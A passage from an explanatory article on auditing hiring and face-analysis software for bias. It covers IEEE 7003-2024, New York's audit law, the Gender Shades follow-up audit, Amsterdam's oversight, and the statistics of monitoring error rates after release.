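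Teams can already follow IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias that IEEE published in January 2025. A team following it keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias from the first plans until the system goes out of use. The team identifies the people affected, checks how well the data represent them, assesses the risks and watches for changes after release. Like IEEE 7000, the standard describes a process, so two companies can follow it and set very different limits.

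### When an audit changes a product

Critics worry that audits and checklists become a formality that makes a biased product look approved. New York's experience is good evidence for this, since an employer there can hire an auditor, publish an audit of random numbers, change nothing and still describe its software as audited. Internal checks may not be much better. According to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, most companies' fairness efforts consist of checklists and team discussions without systematic testing.

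In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for face analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

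The companies were not chosen at random, and the three may already have been working on the problem. They could also improve their scores on a published test without fixing related faults. Even so, the pattern suggests why this audit had more effect than New York's. It applied one test to every product, named the companies side by side so that customers could compare them, and was later repeated. New York's audits are scattered across employers' websites in different formats, and often omit the job the software was used for.

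In Amsterdam, the live results changed the outcome because an elected council was watching the project and one official could end it. The logistics company can create similar conditions by contract. It can require the supplier to let an auditor it chooses run the test, state in advance which result counts as a failure, and give its head of recruitment the authority to stop using the ranking. The supplier can allow this testing without handing over applicants' files. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them only totals, though they then had to trust figures that the city could not always reproduce.

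### Monitoring after release

An audit describes the software at one point in time. Later, the supplier may update it, or the company may open a warehouse in a region with different applicants. New York requires a new audit each year, but only 13 of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some employers had also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard for outsiders to see whether results are getting worse.

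The choice of measure affects how easy monitoring is. Amsterdam could calculate its false positive share from routine records, because it needed only the number of applicants in each group and the results of investigations. The logistics company limits the gap in true positive rates, so it must know how many qualified women the software rejected. Rejected applicants aren't interviewed, so assessors have to judge their applications as well, without seeing the scores.

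Suppose they do this for a whole hiring round with 150 qualified women, and the software overlooked 20% of qualified women at release. Chance alone will often move the figure by a few points, so the company might investigate only if it rises above 26%. It would then notice a true increase to 30% in about five rounds out of six, but an increase to 25% in only about one in three. To detect smaller changes, the company can combine several rounds, and it should compare the combined figure with the result at release. If it compares each round only with the one before, the software can get slightly worse every time without triggering an investigation.
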